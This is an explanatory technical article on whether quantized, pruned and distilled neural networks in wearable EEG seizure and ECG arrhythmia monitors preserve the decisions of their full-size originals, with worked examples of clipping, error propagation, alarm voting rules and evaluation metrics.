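# Do compressed neural networks keep the clinical decisions of their originals in seizure and arrhythmia monitoring?

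## Seizure and arrhythmia monitors and why their networks are compressed

A seizure or arrhythmia monitor is a worn or implanted device that records the electrical activity of the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) or the heart (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) for long periods and raises an alarm when the signal looks dangerous. In many recent designs, a neural network decides when to raise the alarm. The device often runs a compressed network, which is a smaller copy of the full-size network that its developers trained and tested on ordinary computers. The copy usually scores almost as well on average, but it can still classify a particular few seconds of signal differently, and those seconds may be the start of a seizure.

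Seizures are temporary disturbances of the brain's electrical activity, ranging from a brief loss of attention to a full-body convulsion. Frequent seizures raise the risk of injury and can lead to death, so a device that quickly alerts a caregiver or starts treatment could help (Guttag, 2010, *CHB-MIT Scalp EEG Database*). Arrhythmias are abnormal or irregular heartbeats, and many are harmless. Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, distinguish isolated odd beats from irregular sequences of beats, and urgent action is needed mainly for the sequences.

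### From electrode to alarm

In an EEG monitor, electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltages, and the device records the voltage difference between two electrodes as one channel. Each channel is named after the standard positions of its two electrodes, such as F7-T7 on the left side of the head and F8-T8 on the right. A converter turns each channel into a stream of numbers, typically a few hundred per second. Filters remove slow drift, mains hum and some muscle noise. Software then cuts the stream into windows, often a few seconds long, and feeds them to the network one at a time. The network gives each window a seizure score. If the score exceeds the operating threshold, the device treats the window as positive. An alarm rule, such as requiring several positive windows in a row, then determines whether the device alerts anyone.

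An ECG is processed in much the same way, except that its signal comes in beats. Each beat has a sharp spike, the R peak. Many systems find that spike and cut a window around it, and the network then labels the beat. The American standard for testing such algorithms has five classes: normal beats, early beats that start above the ventricles (supraventricular ectopic), beats that start in the ventricles (ventricular ectopic), fusions of a ventricular and a normal beat, and everything else. A single ectopic beat seldom justifies an alarm but a run of them may, so a rhythm alarm depends on a series of labels.

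Other heart monitors skip the search for beats and use windows of fixed length. Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025) designed such a pipeline in *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* for an adhesive patch that records an ECG and heart sounds. Their network separates normal recordings from abnormal ones. The abnormal recordings in their data come from valve disease, aortic disease and murmurs, not arrhythmia, but the steps are the same. The software cuts the signal into three-second windows that overlap by two seconds, so it makes one decision per second. It then takes a majority vote over the latest windows (they suggest five to ten) to smooth out single errors, and sends the stored signal to a clinician if the vote is positive.

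### What the network computes

A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero:

output = ReLU(W·x + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the final outputs fit a set of labelled examples. In a dense layer, every output depends on every input. In a convolution layer, a short row of weights called a filter slides along the signal and gives a large value wherever the signal resembles the filter's shape.

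The last layer yields one raw score per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin, which is the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. Suppose a window from a real seizure gets a logit of 2.1 for "seizure" and 0.4 for "no seizure". The margin is 1.7, softmax gives a seizure probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.7), about 0.85, and the network correctly detects the seizure. With logits of 0.5 and 0.6, the margin would be −0.1 and the network would narrowly miss the seizure. If a device's probability threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the margin must be at least ln 4, about 1.39, for the window to count as positive.

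Some small networks from Lund University and Linköping University in Sweden are a good example because they can be described briefly and the same group later compared them with compressed copies. In *VNN*, a paper on networks that are easier to verify formally, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) trained a separate network for each patient. The EEG network takes 2,048 inputs, which would fit four seconds of two channels at 256 samples per second. It has a convolution layer with 3 filters of length 100 and another with 5 filters of length 200, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every small group of neighbours. A dense layer of 40 neurons and two logits follow. The ECG network is simpler. It has 320 inputs (about nine-tenths of a second, if they come from one channel at 360 samples per second), one convolution layer with 3 filters of length 64, a dense layer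 of 40 neurons, and two logits for "normal" and "arrhythmia".

### The two datasets behind most results

The EEG networks were trained on CHB-MIT, a public collection from Children's Hospital Boston. It covers 22 patients between 1.5 and 22 years old whose seizures treatment had not controlled. Doctors had withdrawn their medication and monitored them for up to several days, partly to see whether surgery might help. Guttag counts 23 cases because one girl was recorded again a year and a half later. A twenty-fourth case was added at the end of 2010. Most files hold 23 channels at 256 samples per second. Annotations mark the beginning and end of 198 seizures.

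Seizures are rare even in these recordings. Only 129 of the 664 files, most of which are an hour long, contain a seizure, and most of the activity in those 129 is ordinary. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right almost all the time, so accuracy over the full recordings is a poor measure of how well a detector finds seizures.

MIT-BIH, the standard ECG collection, is older. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes 48 two-channel recordings of about half an hour each, sampled 360 times per second, from 47 people whom Boston's Beth Israel Hospital monitored between 1975 and 1979. Two cardiologists independently checked the labels of about 110,000 beats and settled their disagreements by consensus. The compilers drew 23 of the recordings at random and chose the other 25 because they contained uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, so the collection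 doesn't show how often such beats occur in the general population. Silva and colleagues count about 83% of the beats as normal, 6.6% as ventricular ectopic and 2.5% as supraventricular ectopic. Here too, a program that called every beat normal would be about 83% accurate.

If researchers put beats from one person in both the training and the test set, the network can learn that person's heartbeat and score far better than it would on a stranger. Silva and colleagues cite an ECG network that reached 98.3% accuracy on a 70:30 split of the data and 92.1% when the test patients were new. Each of the Swedish networks is designed for one patient, so testing it on that patient is reasonable, but its score applies only to that patient.

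Their test sets are also tiny. In the *VNN* experiments, an EEG case had 252 windows on average, although a single hour of recording yields several hundred. The experiments used a fifth of these windows for testing, about 50 on average and 9 in the smallest case. The ECG experiments used the 14 people with at least two kinds of heartbeat, with roughly 120 test beats each. On 50 windows, one flip (a window that the original and the compressed network decide differently) can move accuracy by two percentage points. The two networks can also have identical accuracy despite flips, because a flip that corrects an error offsets one that introduces an error.

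### What a microcontroller can hold

Wearable monitors run on microcontrollers, single chips that combine a modest processor with a little memory. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives typical clock speeds of 40 to 400 MHz and power budgets on the order of milliwatts. Machine-learning programs for these chips often must fit in 64 to 256 kB of memory.

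Even a modest network needs more memory than that. The uncompressed heartbeat classifier in *Arrhythmia Classifier using Binarized Convolutional Neural Network for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2022) has 67,376 weights. At four bytes each, in the usual 32-bit format, the weights alone take 263 KB. At one byte each, they would take 66 KB. Using fewer bits also saves energy. According to Abushahla and colleagues, an 8-bit multiplication uses about a twentieth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point multiplication, and an 8-bit addition uses about a thirtieth of the energy of a 32-bit floating-point addition.

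A monitor's energy use determines how long it runs between charges. *Energy-Efficient Seizure Detection Suitable for low-power Applications* (2024) describes an earlier seizure detector that drew 7.34 mA on a common ARM chip and ran for just under 41 hours, which implies a 300 mAh battery recharged at least every other day. That detector used decision trees, not a neural network. A convolutional network on another microcontroller used an average of 140 microwatts and detected 85% of seizures.

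Why not leave the network uncompressed and send the raw signal to a server? One answer is that radio is expensive, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured how expensive. Their 8-bit network, with about 16,000 parameters, used 0.086 millijoules per decision on a chip with a neural accelerator. At one decision per second that is 0.086 milliwatts. Continuous Bluetooth transmission cost more at every realistic data rate:

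| Strategy | Mean power | Relative to the on-device network |
|---|---|---|
| Network on the device, with accelerator | 0.086 mW | 1 |
| Network on the device, ordinary processor | 0.606 mW | 7 |
| Streaming 512 bytes per second | 0.31 mW | 3.6 |
| Streaming 2,048 bytes per second | 1.145 mW | 13 |
| Streaming 12,000 bytes per second | 2.64 mW | 31 |

Which row applies depends on the signal. A single-lead ECG produces some 600 to 1,000 bytes per second, so the saving for a plain heart monitor is nearer the low end and may disappear without the accelerator. Twenty-three channels of EEG at CHB-MIT's rate and resolution produce 11,776 bytes per second, which is at the top of the table's range. The figures leave out the sensors, which draw power either way. Four of the six authors also work for NXP, which makes the chips. Still, energy use alone looks like a strong reason not to stream EEG with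 many channels.

For a simple ECG patch, the other reasons matter more. Relying on a server adds delay, and monitoring stops if the connection drops, so a device meant to detect seizures at night could miss one. *EEG2MCU* (2026), a study of EEG networks on wearable microcontrollers, also lists privacy as a reason. *Wearable Technologies and AI at the Far Edge for Chronic Heart Failure* (Shumba, Montanaro and colleagues, 2023) raises the same concern, and names continuous data transfer over vulnerable wireless channels as one of the main reasons patients and doctors are reluctant to accept such systems.

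The original networks keep growing. *EEG2MCU* traces EEG models from compact convolutional networks to foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, and describes a widening gap between the models' demands and what a wearable chip can hold. Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026), in *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, report the same trend in ECG models and treat compression as a key way to fit them on a smartwatch.

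### Three ways to make the copy

Pruning zeroes the weights that seem to matter least, or removes whole filters and neurons. Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Distillation trains a new network, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the original.

In *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) pruned their per-patient EEG and ECG networks by zeroing every weight below a tenth of the largest, quantized the weights to formats as coarse as 4-bit integers, and distilled copies at nine settings. Networks this small are probably more a test bed for the comparison than a case where compression is unavoidable. But they represent a fairly common situation, in which a "medical-grade" original is too big for the implant or wearable and a compact copy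 replaces it.

In that situation the developers have measured the original network's sensitivity and false alarms, and they may have set its operating threshold with a clinician's advice. But the patient wears the compressed copy, and the findings about the original may not all hold for it.

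## How pruning, quantization and distillation change a network's output

Whether those findings carry over to a compressed network depends partly on how much of the original it keeps. Quantization keeps all of the original's weights in rounded form, pruning keeps some of them, and distillation keeps none.

### Quantization

A quantized network stores each number as a small integer q, together with a step size s, the scale, that many numbers share. Abushahla and colleagues give the conversion and its approximate inverse as

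q = clamp(round(x/s + z), q_min, q_max) and x ≈ s·(q − z).

Here x is the original number and z, the zero point, is the integer that represents the real number 0. The clamp function raises values below q_min to q_min and lowers values above q_max to q_max. For signed 8-bit integers, these limits are −128 and 127. With a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, a weight of 0.834 becomes 83.4, rounds to 83 and converts back to 0.83, an error of 0.004. For any number between −1.28 and 1.27, the error is at most half a step (0.005). A weight of 2 is outside that range, so it converts back to 1.27, an error of 0.73.

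Developers often set the scale to the largest absolute weight divided by 127 so that all the weights fit inside the range. With fewer bits, the steps are much coarser. If the largest weight is 1.27, a signed 4-bit format (−8 to 7) has a step of 0.18, and a weight of 0.834 becomes 0.91. One very large weight also coarsens the step for every weight that shares its scale, so developers usually give each filter its own scale.

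Activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, are harder to quantize than weights because they change with the signal, while weights stay fixed after training and have a known range. Developers therefore calibrate by running sample recordings through the original network, noting the activations in each layer and choosing a range. Min-max calibration covers every value in the sample, while percentile calibration leaves out the extremes, for example the lowest and highest 1%. A device can also compute a new range for every window, but this takes time and energy.

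Suppose the activations after a ReLU layer run from 0 to 4 in the calibration sample. With 256 levels, the step is about 0.016 and the rounding error is at most 0.008. Then a spike in the signal produces an activation of 9. The clamp cuts it to 4, an error of 5, which is over 600 times the largest rounding error. The next layer receives the same value as it would for an activation of 4 or 6. Extending the range to 9 would avoid this clipping but make the maximum rounding error on ordinary values 2.25 times as large.

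Percentile calibration clips the most extreme values so that the remaining range can be divided into finer steps. This is reasonable when the extremes are noise, but in a seizure monitor they may come from the seizure itself. *Efficient EEG Seizure Detection* (Ahlawat, 2026) describes this risk for ranges fixed in advance, although the loss in that study was tiny. Min-max calibration does not prevent seizures from being clipped if the calibration sample contains none, which can easily happen when the sample is drawn at random from continuous recordings.

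By contrast, a very wide range loses detail in ordinary EEG. Tegon, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *FEMBA on the Edge*, found that about 96% of the signals in a large hospital EEG collection lay within roughly ±20 microvolts, and the rest were much larger. If an 8-bit range covered ±500 microvolts, each step would be 3.9 microvolts, leaving only about ten levels to represent most of the signals.

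Heart monitors have a similar problem with weak signals. In asystole, the heart produces almost no electrical activity and the trace is nearly flat. An 8-bit input with a range of ±5 millivolts has steps of 0.039 millivolts, and anything smaller than half a step becomes zero. A faint ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that calls for a shock, might measure 0.1 millivolts from trough to peak, which is fewer than three steps. Rescaling each window to a standard size before quantization would enlarge the faint rhythm, but it would also remove the amplitude difference that helps to identify asystole.

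Rounding activations can reduce accuracy far more than rounding weights. In Tegon and colleagues' network, which separates normal from abnormal EEG, rounding only the weights to 8 bits barely lowered accuracy, but rounding the activations as well lowered it from 82% to 56%, and more calibration data did not help. The network carries a running state through the signal, a design known for extreme activations. Ordinary convolutional networks usually tolerate 8 bits better.

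The methods described so far are forms of post-training quantization, in which developers round a finished network and change nothing else. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training itself. On every pass, software rounds the weights and activations, converts them back and computes the error of the resulting output. Rounding is a step function with zero slope almost everywhere, so training that adjusts weights by following slopes would stall. Developers usually avoid this by treating the slope as 1 inside the quantization range and 0 outside it. Training then tends to settle on weights that can shift slightly without doing much harm. In the EEG network of Tegon and colleagues, quantization-aware training restored 8-bit accuracy to 81% but could not restore accuracy with 4-bit activations.

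Post-training quantization keeps every weight inside the quantization range within half a step of its original value. Quantization-aware training doesn't limit how far the weights can move, and it usually trains the network to match the correct labels rather than the original network's output. The resulting network may therefore be more accurate than one quantized after training, yet differ from the original on more windows.

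### Pruning

Magnitude pruning, the simplest kind of pruning, deletes the smallest weights, so the error in each deleted weight is as large as the weight itself. In the pruned Swedish EEG and ECG networks, this error could be almost 10% of the largest weight. Rounding weights to 8 bits causes an error of at most 0.4% of the largest weight.

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, but a weight's effect also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 0.05 on an activation of 8 contributes 0.4 to the next layer, while a weight of 0.3 on an activation of 0.1 contributes only 0.03. Magnitude pruning would delete the first and keep the second. Wanda, one of the methods applied to image classifiers in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), instead ranks weights by the product of weight and typical activation. It could still remove important weights from a seizure monitor, because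 a neuron that is active only during seizures has a low typical activation, so its outgoing weights would rank low.

Pruning hurts some classes and unusual examples far more than others. For each class, Zhang located the small part of the original network that decisions about that class depend on. Restoring the deleted weights in that part reversed most of the damage to the class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed much less.

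Scattered zeros save little time on a processor that carries out the multiplications anyway. Structured pruning therefore removes whole neurons, filters or channels, which leaves a smaller, ordinary network but discards useful weights along with useless ones. A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, keeps the two weights that are largest in magnitude in every block of four. Because every block keeps the same number, this method deletes the 0.4 from a block of 0.6, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 but keeps the 0.05 in a block of 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Some graphics processors can use this pattern to save time, but a typical microcontroller can't.

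Developers can also prune the input. Ahlawat cut a seizure detector from 18 EEG channels to 8, keeping those to which the network's training error was most sensitive. Later training cannot recover information from the other ten. Because the ranking pooled many patients, it could also exclude a channel that matters greatly to one of them. Ahlawat trained a new 8-channel network from scratch, applied 2:4 sparsity and then trained the remaining weights further, so the final network kept none of the original's weights.

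Pruned networks are normally retrained, which can bring their accuracy close to the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), a paper on formally comparing two networks layer by layer, includes a test on small networks that sort two kinds of rice grain with about 93% accuracy. After losing 90% of their hidden neurons and being retrained with five more passes through the training data, they reached 92–93%. According to *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024), accuracy straight after pruning barely correlates with accuracy after retraining. This suggests that retraining shapes the final network at least as much as the choice of weights to delete.

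Accuracy can return without the old function returning with it. Imagine a detector that measures seizure activity on two EEG channels, a and b, and has the margin

a + b − 1.

Suppose a detector measures activity a and b in two channels and reports a seizure when the margin a + b − 1 is positive. A seizure with a = b = 0.8 has a margin of 0.6. Pruning deletes the weight on b, which lowers the margin to −0.2, and the detector misses the seizure. Retraining then doubles the weight on a, making the margin 2a − 1. If the two channels have equal activity throughout the training data, this matches the original margin and accuracy recovers completely. But if the electrode for a comes loose during a seizure, so that a = 0.2 and b = 1.2, the original network has a margin of 0.4 and detects the seizure, while the retrained copy has a margin of −0.6 and misses it.

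Ordinary retraining does not penalize such a change, because it compares the copy's output with the label, not with the original's output. One remedy is to use the original as the target. In *STARFISH*, Maon, Melamed and Shamir (2026) retrained pruned image classifiers so that the signals inside each block of layers pointed in the same direction as in the original. For one network with 80% of its weights removed, this brought accuracy to 73%, compared with 57% for retraining on labels with the same small sample and 82% for the original. The copy's output probabilities also moved much closer to the original's.

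A compressed network can be as accurate as its original and still make different decisions, even without retraining. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared language models with quantized and pruned copies. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers could change, and as many as 13.6% did with some quantization methods.

### Distillation

Distillation uses the original network, the "teacher", to train a new one, the "student". The student usually starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's probabilities, often together with the correct labels. *Research on a Lightweight Arrhythmia Classification Model Based on Knowledge Distillation* (An, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four heart rhythms. The label for a recording of atrial fibrillation names only that rhythm. The teacher may give atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.8, a fast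 rhythm from above the ventricles 0.1, and the other two rhythms 0.05 each. These probabilities also give the student information about which rhythms resemble each other.

A common form of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = (1 − α)·H(y, q₁) + α·T²·KL(p_T ‖ q_T).

The first term, the cross-entropy H, penalizes the student when its probabilities q₁ give the correct label y a low value. The second penalizes differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. This is the sum over all classes of p·ln(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The number α sets the weight of the teacher's outputs relative to the labels.

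Before applying softmax, the training software divides the logits of both networks by the temperature T. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at T = 1, but 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 4. With many classes, this softening makes the small probabilities large enough to influence the student. It also weakens the training signal by a factor of roughly T², which the T² in the loss offsets. Once training ends, the student runs at T = 1, as *From Foundation ECG Models to NISQ Learners* (2026) explains for a distilled ECG network. A teacher with only the classes "seizure" and "no seizure" has no similarities among wrong classes to pass on, so the student can learn only how large the teacher's margin is on each window.

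The student can have different layers from its teacher, and none of its weights corresponds to a particular weight in the original. It can even use a different input. An and colleagues distilled a teacher that uses several ECG leads into a student that uses one and is about 1,243 times smaller. The reduction is sometimes much smaller. In *DistilCLIP-EEG* (2025), distillation reduced the EEG part of the seizure detector from 30.8 to 17.9 million parameters, which is still far too many for the microcontrollers described earlier.

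### How closely students match their teachers

A student network's different weights would not matter if it learned its teacher's function perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely students match their teachers. On handwritten digits, a small student with the same design as its teacher gave the same answer on over 99% of test images. On a harder task with 100 kinds of object, a larger student, again with its teacher's design, agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80%. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

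A student with the same architecture as its teacher could match it exactly by having the same weights, so lack of capacity can't explain the gap between them. Training failed to find that solution. In a simplified experiment, a student disagreed with its teacher on about a fifth of the images it had been trained on to imitate the teacher. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started students from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture, the student still ended up far from the teacher, but at three-eighths, agreement jumped to nearly 100%.

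That result suggests that, for monitors, retraining a pruned copy on the original's outputs may preserve more decisions than distilling into a fresh network, because pruned and quantized copies start from the original's final weights and distilled students normally do not. However, the experiment used neither pruning nor medical signals.

Students and teachers can also agree simply because both are right. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, controlled for this with over 4,000 models. They compared distilled students with networks that had the same design and starting weights but trained without the teacher. On spoken commands, the students disagreed with the teacher on 11.4% of test clips and the independent networks on 14.4%. On one image dataset, distillation made almost no difference (15.1%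 against 15.3%). When the teacher had trained on artificially varied images, the gap widened, with figures of 13.6% and 19.6%.

When students did move closer to the teacher, they copied its mistakes disproportionately. With the varied images, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on those it got right. Part of this difference is probably unavoidable, because independent networks already agree on most of the easy, correct cases, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. A monitor that inherits a mistake is still wrong, but its decision has not flipped. If the student misses the same seizures as the original, the sensitivity measured on the original still applies to the student.

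More recent studies report better results for distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studied networks that classify sprays of particles in physics experiments, with students as small as 16,000 parameters, about the size of the network in the heart patch described earlier. Distillation lowered the divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities in all 30 student-teacher pairs, by more than half on average. Agreement depended on how confident the teacher was. A student with a smaller divergence can still make different decisions from its teacher, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) recommends measuring both divergence and agreement. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students closer to their teachers tended to gain more accuracy, but agreement was always below 100%.

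None of these experiments used EEG or ECG, and tasks with many classes leave more room for disagreement than a choice between two, so the percentages don't transfer to a seizure detector. Disagreements probably still need to be counted directly. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) similarly argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation. Training data for seizure detectors also contains few seizures, which gives a student few chances to learn what its teacher does during one.

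### How an error travels to the logits

The layers of a quantized or pruned copy still line up with those of the original, so the difference between the two networks can be followed exactly from layer to layer. Let h be the activations entering a layer of the original, and W and b its weights and offsets. A prime marks the same quantities in the compressed network. Before the ReLU, the two layers compute

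x = W·h + b and x′ = W′·h′ + b′.

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding and subtracting W′·h, gives

x − x′ = (W − W′)·h + W′·(h − h′) + (b − b′).

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) bases its comparison of compressed networks on this identity. The first term is new error, the change in the weights times the signal. The second is inherited error, the compressed weights times the difference caused by earlier layers. The third is the change in the offsets. If the device also quantizes activations, h′ includes their rounding and clipping errors.

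The ReLU then leaves the difference between x and x′ unchanged if both are positive and reduces it to zero if both are negative. If only one is positive, part of the difference remains. A ReLU therefore never enlarges an error, but the next layer's weights can. For a pruned neuron, Li and colleagues set the compressed activation to zero, so the error equals the neuron's original activation. At the last layer, x − x′ is the output difference Δ, with one value for each logit.

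The identity is of little use for distilled students. A student with different layers has no W′ to subtract from W. If the student has the same layers but started from different random weights, W − W′ is typically as large as the weights.

A chain of two weights illustrates the recursion. The input is 2, and quantization rounds the first weight from 0.834 to 0.83 and the second, which leads to the seizure logit, from 0.516 to 0.52. After the first weight, the activation is 1.668 in the original and 1.66 in the copy, a difference of 0.008. The second weight adds a new error of (0.516 − 0.52)·1.668, about −0.0067, and the inherited error is 0.52·0.008, about 0.0042. These partly cancel, so the logit changes by only about 0.0025. Forty such paths into the same logit could change it by 0.1 if all their errors had the same sign, but errors with mixed signs would largely cancel. Maon and colleagues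 warn that in a deeper network, errors from pruning can accumulate and grow from layer to layer.

Suppose a spike drives the original's activation to 9 and the copy clips it to 4. The new error is −0.004·9 = −0.036 and the inherited error is 0.52·5 = 2.6, so the copy's seizure logit is 2.56 lower than the original's. The seizure detected in the earlier softmax example had a margin of 1.7, so an error of this size would cause it to be missed.

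## When a changed output becomes a changed alarm

If clipping makes the compressed network miss one window of a seizure, the device may still raise the alarm. Whether it does depends on how close the score was to the operating threshold and on how the device combines neighbouring windows.

### From one window to an alarm

A window's classification changes only if compression moves its score across the threshold. With the earlier probability threshold of 0.8 (a margin of 1.39), a window with an original margin of 1.7 changes from positive to negative if compression lowers the margin by more than 0.31. A window with an original margin of 5 stays positive even if compression lowers the margin by 3.6.

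The number of flips therefore depends on how many windows lie near the threshold as well as on the size of the errors. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived an approximation for small errors and tested it on 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. For a monitor, it would read

share of windows that flip ≈ ρ · (average size of Δ) / 2.

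Here Δ is the change in margin, and ρ is the share of windows per unit of distance from the threshold, measured right next to it. The formula divides by 2 because only half of the changes push a window towards the threshold. If 10% of windows lie within one unit of the threshold, evenly spread, and compression changes margins by 0.1 on average, about 0.5% of windows flip. The formula assumes that errors raise and lower margins equally often, as they did in Felicio's language models. That assumption could fail in a seizure monitor if clipping mostly lowers the seizure score.

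Most devices don't act on a single window. Seizures usually last much longer than one window, so an isolated positive is more likely to be noise. The detector in *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) requires 8 of 10 consecutive segments to be positive. *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) uses a looser rule of 3 positive seconds out of 10, which adds 3 seconds of delay. For heart monitors that take a majority vote, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest voting over a period about as long as the shortest clinically important event. Voting over a longer period filters out more noise but slows detection.

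Suppose a device raises an alarm when at least 3 of the last 5 windows are positive (1), and a seizure begins in window 3:

| Network and seizure | Windows 1 to 10 | Alarm starts |
|---|---|---|
| Original, long seizure | 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | window 5 |
| Compressed, window 7 flipped | 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 | window 5 |
| Compressed, window 4 flipped | 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | window 6 |
| Original, short seizure | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | window 5 |
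| Compressed, window 4 flipped | 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | never |

In the long seizure, a flip in window 7 does not change when the alarm starts, and a flip in window 4 delays it by one window. In the short seizure, a flip in window 4 prevents the alarm, because the original had only just enough positive windows to trigger it. Flips can also cause false alarms. If the original has two false positives scattered among five windows, a third triggers the alarm.

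Such rules work well against scattered errors but much less well against runs of errors. Windows often overlap, as they do in the heart patch, so a waveform that the compressed network misclassifies in one window probably affects the next one too. In *costream* (2025), a study of wearable fall detectors, scoring a continuous stream instead of separate windows changed which method performed best in 6 of 20 configurations, and the differences were larger where false alarms clustered in time.

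A flip can also break up a run of abnormal heartbeats. Three or more ventricular beats in a row at a fast rate count as ventricular tachycardia, which can be dangerous. If compression relabels the middle beat of a run of three as normal, only two isolated ectopic beats remain and a rhythm alarm may not sound. MIT-BIH contains roughly 7,000 ventricular ectopic beats, so this flip would lower measured sensitivity to them by about 0.01 percentage points.

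### How evaluators score a monitor

A caregiver wants to know how many seizures the device catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how quickly it reacts. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed a scoring framework that answers the first two questions. It compares the seizures that experts marked with the events that the algorithm reported. Any overlap counts as a detection, even if the reported event falls up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it. The software merges events less than 90 seconds apart and splits those longer than five minutes. It then computes

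sensitivity = detected seizures / all seizures,

precision = correct detections / all detections,

along with false alarms per day and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. The framework also scores the recording second by second, but it leaves out accuracy and specificity, which mean little when seizures are so rare.

The tolerances make sense for reviewing recordings, since even experts disagree about when a seizure starts and ends. But a compressed network could raise every alarm half a minute late and keep nearly the same SzCORE scores. For a device meant to summon help, evaluators should also report the detection delay, the time from the marked start of the seizure to the alarm. The rules also don't penalize interrupted alarms. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on EEG analysis with similar rules, notes that several detections near one seizure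 add no false alarms.

The largest recent test with SzCORE shows how much the threshold matters. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of hospital EEG from 65 patients, with 398 seizures. One team entered three versions of its detector, S4Seizure, with different thresholds:

| Version | Sensitivity | Precision | False alarms per day | F1 |
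|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 30% | 25% | 2 | 27% |
| v1 | 49% | 19% | 7 | 27% |
| v3 | 56% | 14% | 13 | 22% |

Versions 1 and 2 have the same F1 score, but version 1 catches 49% of seizures and version 2 catches 30%. If compression lowered every output score by the same amount, it would act like a higher threshold and could turn version 1 into version 2 without changing F1. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), a defibrillator study, recommends refitting the threshold after quantization.

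Flips probably affect short seizures most, because short seizures produce few positive windows. They are also already the hardest to detect. In the test by Dan and colleagues, seizures detected by fewer than a quarter of the algorithms had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those detected by more than three-quarters.

For heartbeats, the American AAMI standard sorts 15 beat types into the five classes described earlier. Silva and colleagues note that it counts beats with a bundle branch block, a conduction fault, as normal, so confusing these with normal beats does not count as an error. The most useful measures are sensitivity, precision and the false positive rate for each class, not overall accuracy. The standard also excludes stretches of ventricular flutter and fibrillation from the analysis. A compressed network with excellent AAMI scores may therefore never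 have been tested on the rhythms that most urgently need an alarm.

### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Consider a test with 10,000 windows, 500 of them from seizures:

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure windows missed | 50 | 150 |
| False positives | 450 | 350 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

Both networks make 500 errors, so they have the same accuracy. They also have the same precision, because half of the windows each network flags contain a seizure. But the compressed network misses three times as many seizure windows as the original.

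A harmful flip is a window that only the original got right, and a beneficial flip is one that only the compressed network got right. They determine the change in accuracy exactly:

change in accuracy = (beneficial flips − harmful flips) / number of windows.

Equal accuracy means only that as many windows flipped from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In this test, at least 100 flipped each way, because the compressed network misses 100 more seizure windows and raises 100 fewer false positives. If the two networks never made the same error, 500 flipped each way. Between 2% and 10% of the windows therefore flipped. The totals in the table can't narrow that range, so the developer has to compare the two networks window by window.

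The totals don't show how many alarms changed either. Suppose the 500 seizure windows come from ten seizures of 50 windows each, and the original network misses five windows in each. If the compressed network's 100 additional misses are spread evenly, it still detects 35 windows per seizure and may raise every alarm. But if 90 of those misses fall in just two seizures, it detects no windows in either. Sensitivity per window is 70% in both cases, but in the second the patient loses two alarms out of ten.

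*Accuracy is Not All You Need* explains why harmful and beneficial flips often balance in language models, even though a good network makes far more correct decisions than errors. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so compression changes these more easily. When one 4-bit method compressed a 70-billion-parameter model, 5% of its correct answers to a set of exam questions changed, compared with 13% of its wrong ones. In the seizure example, 100 harmful flips are about 1% of the original's 9,500 correct decisions, while 100 beneficial flips are 20% of its 500 errors.

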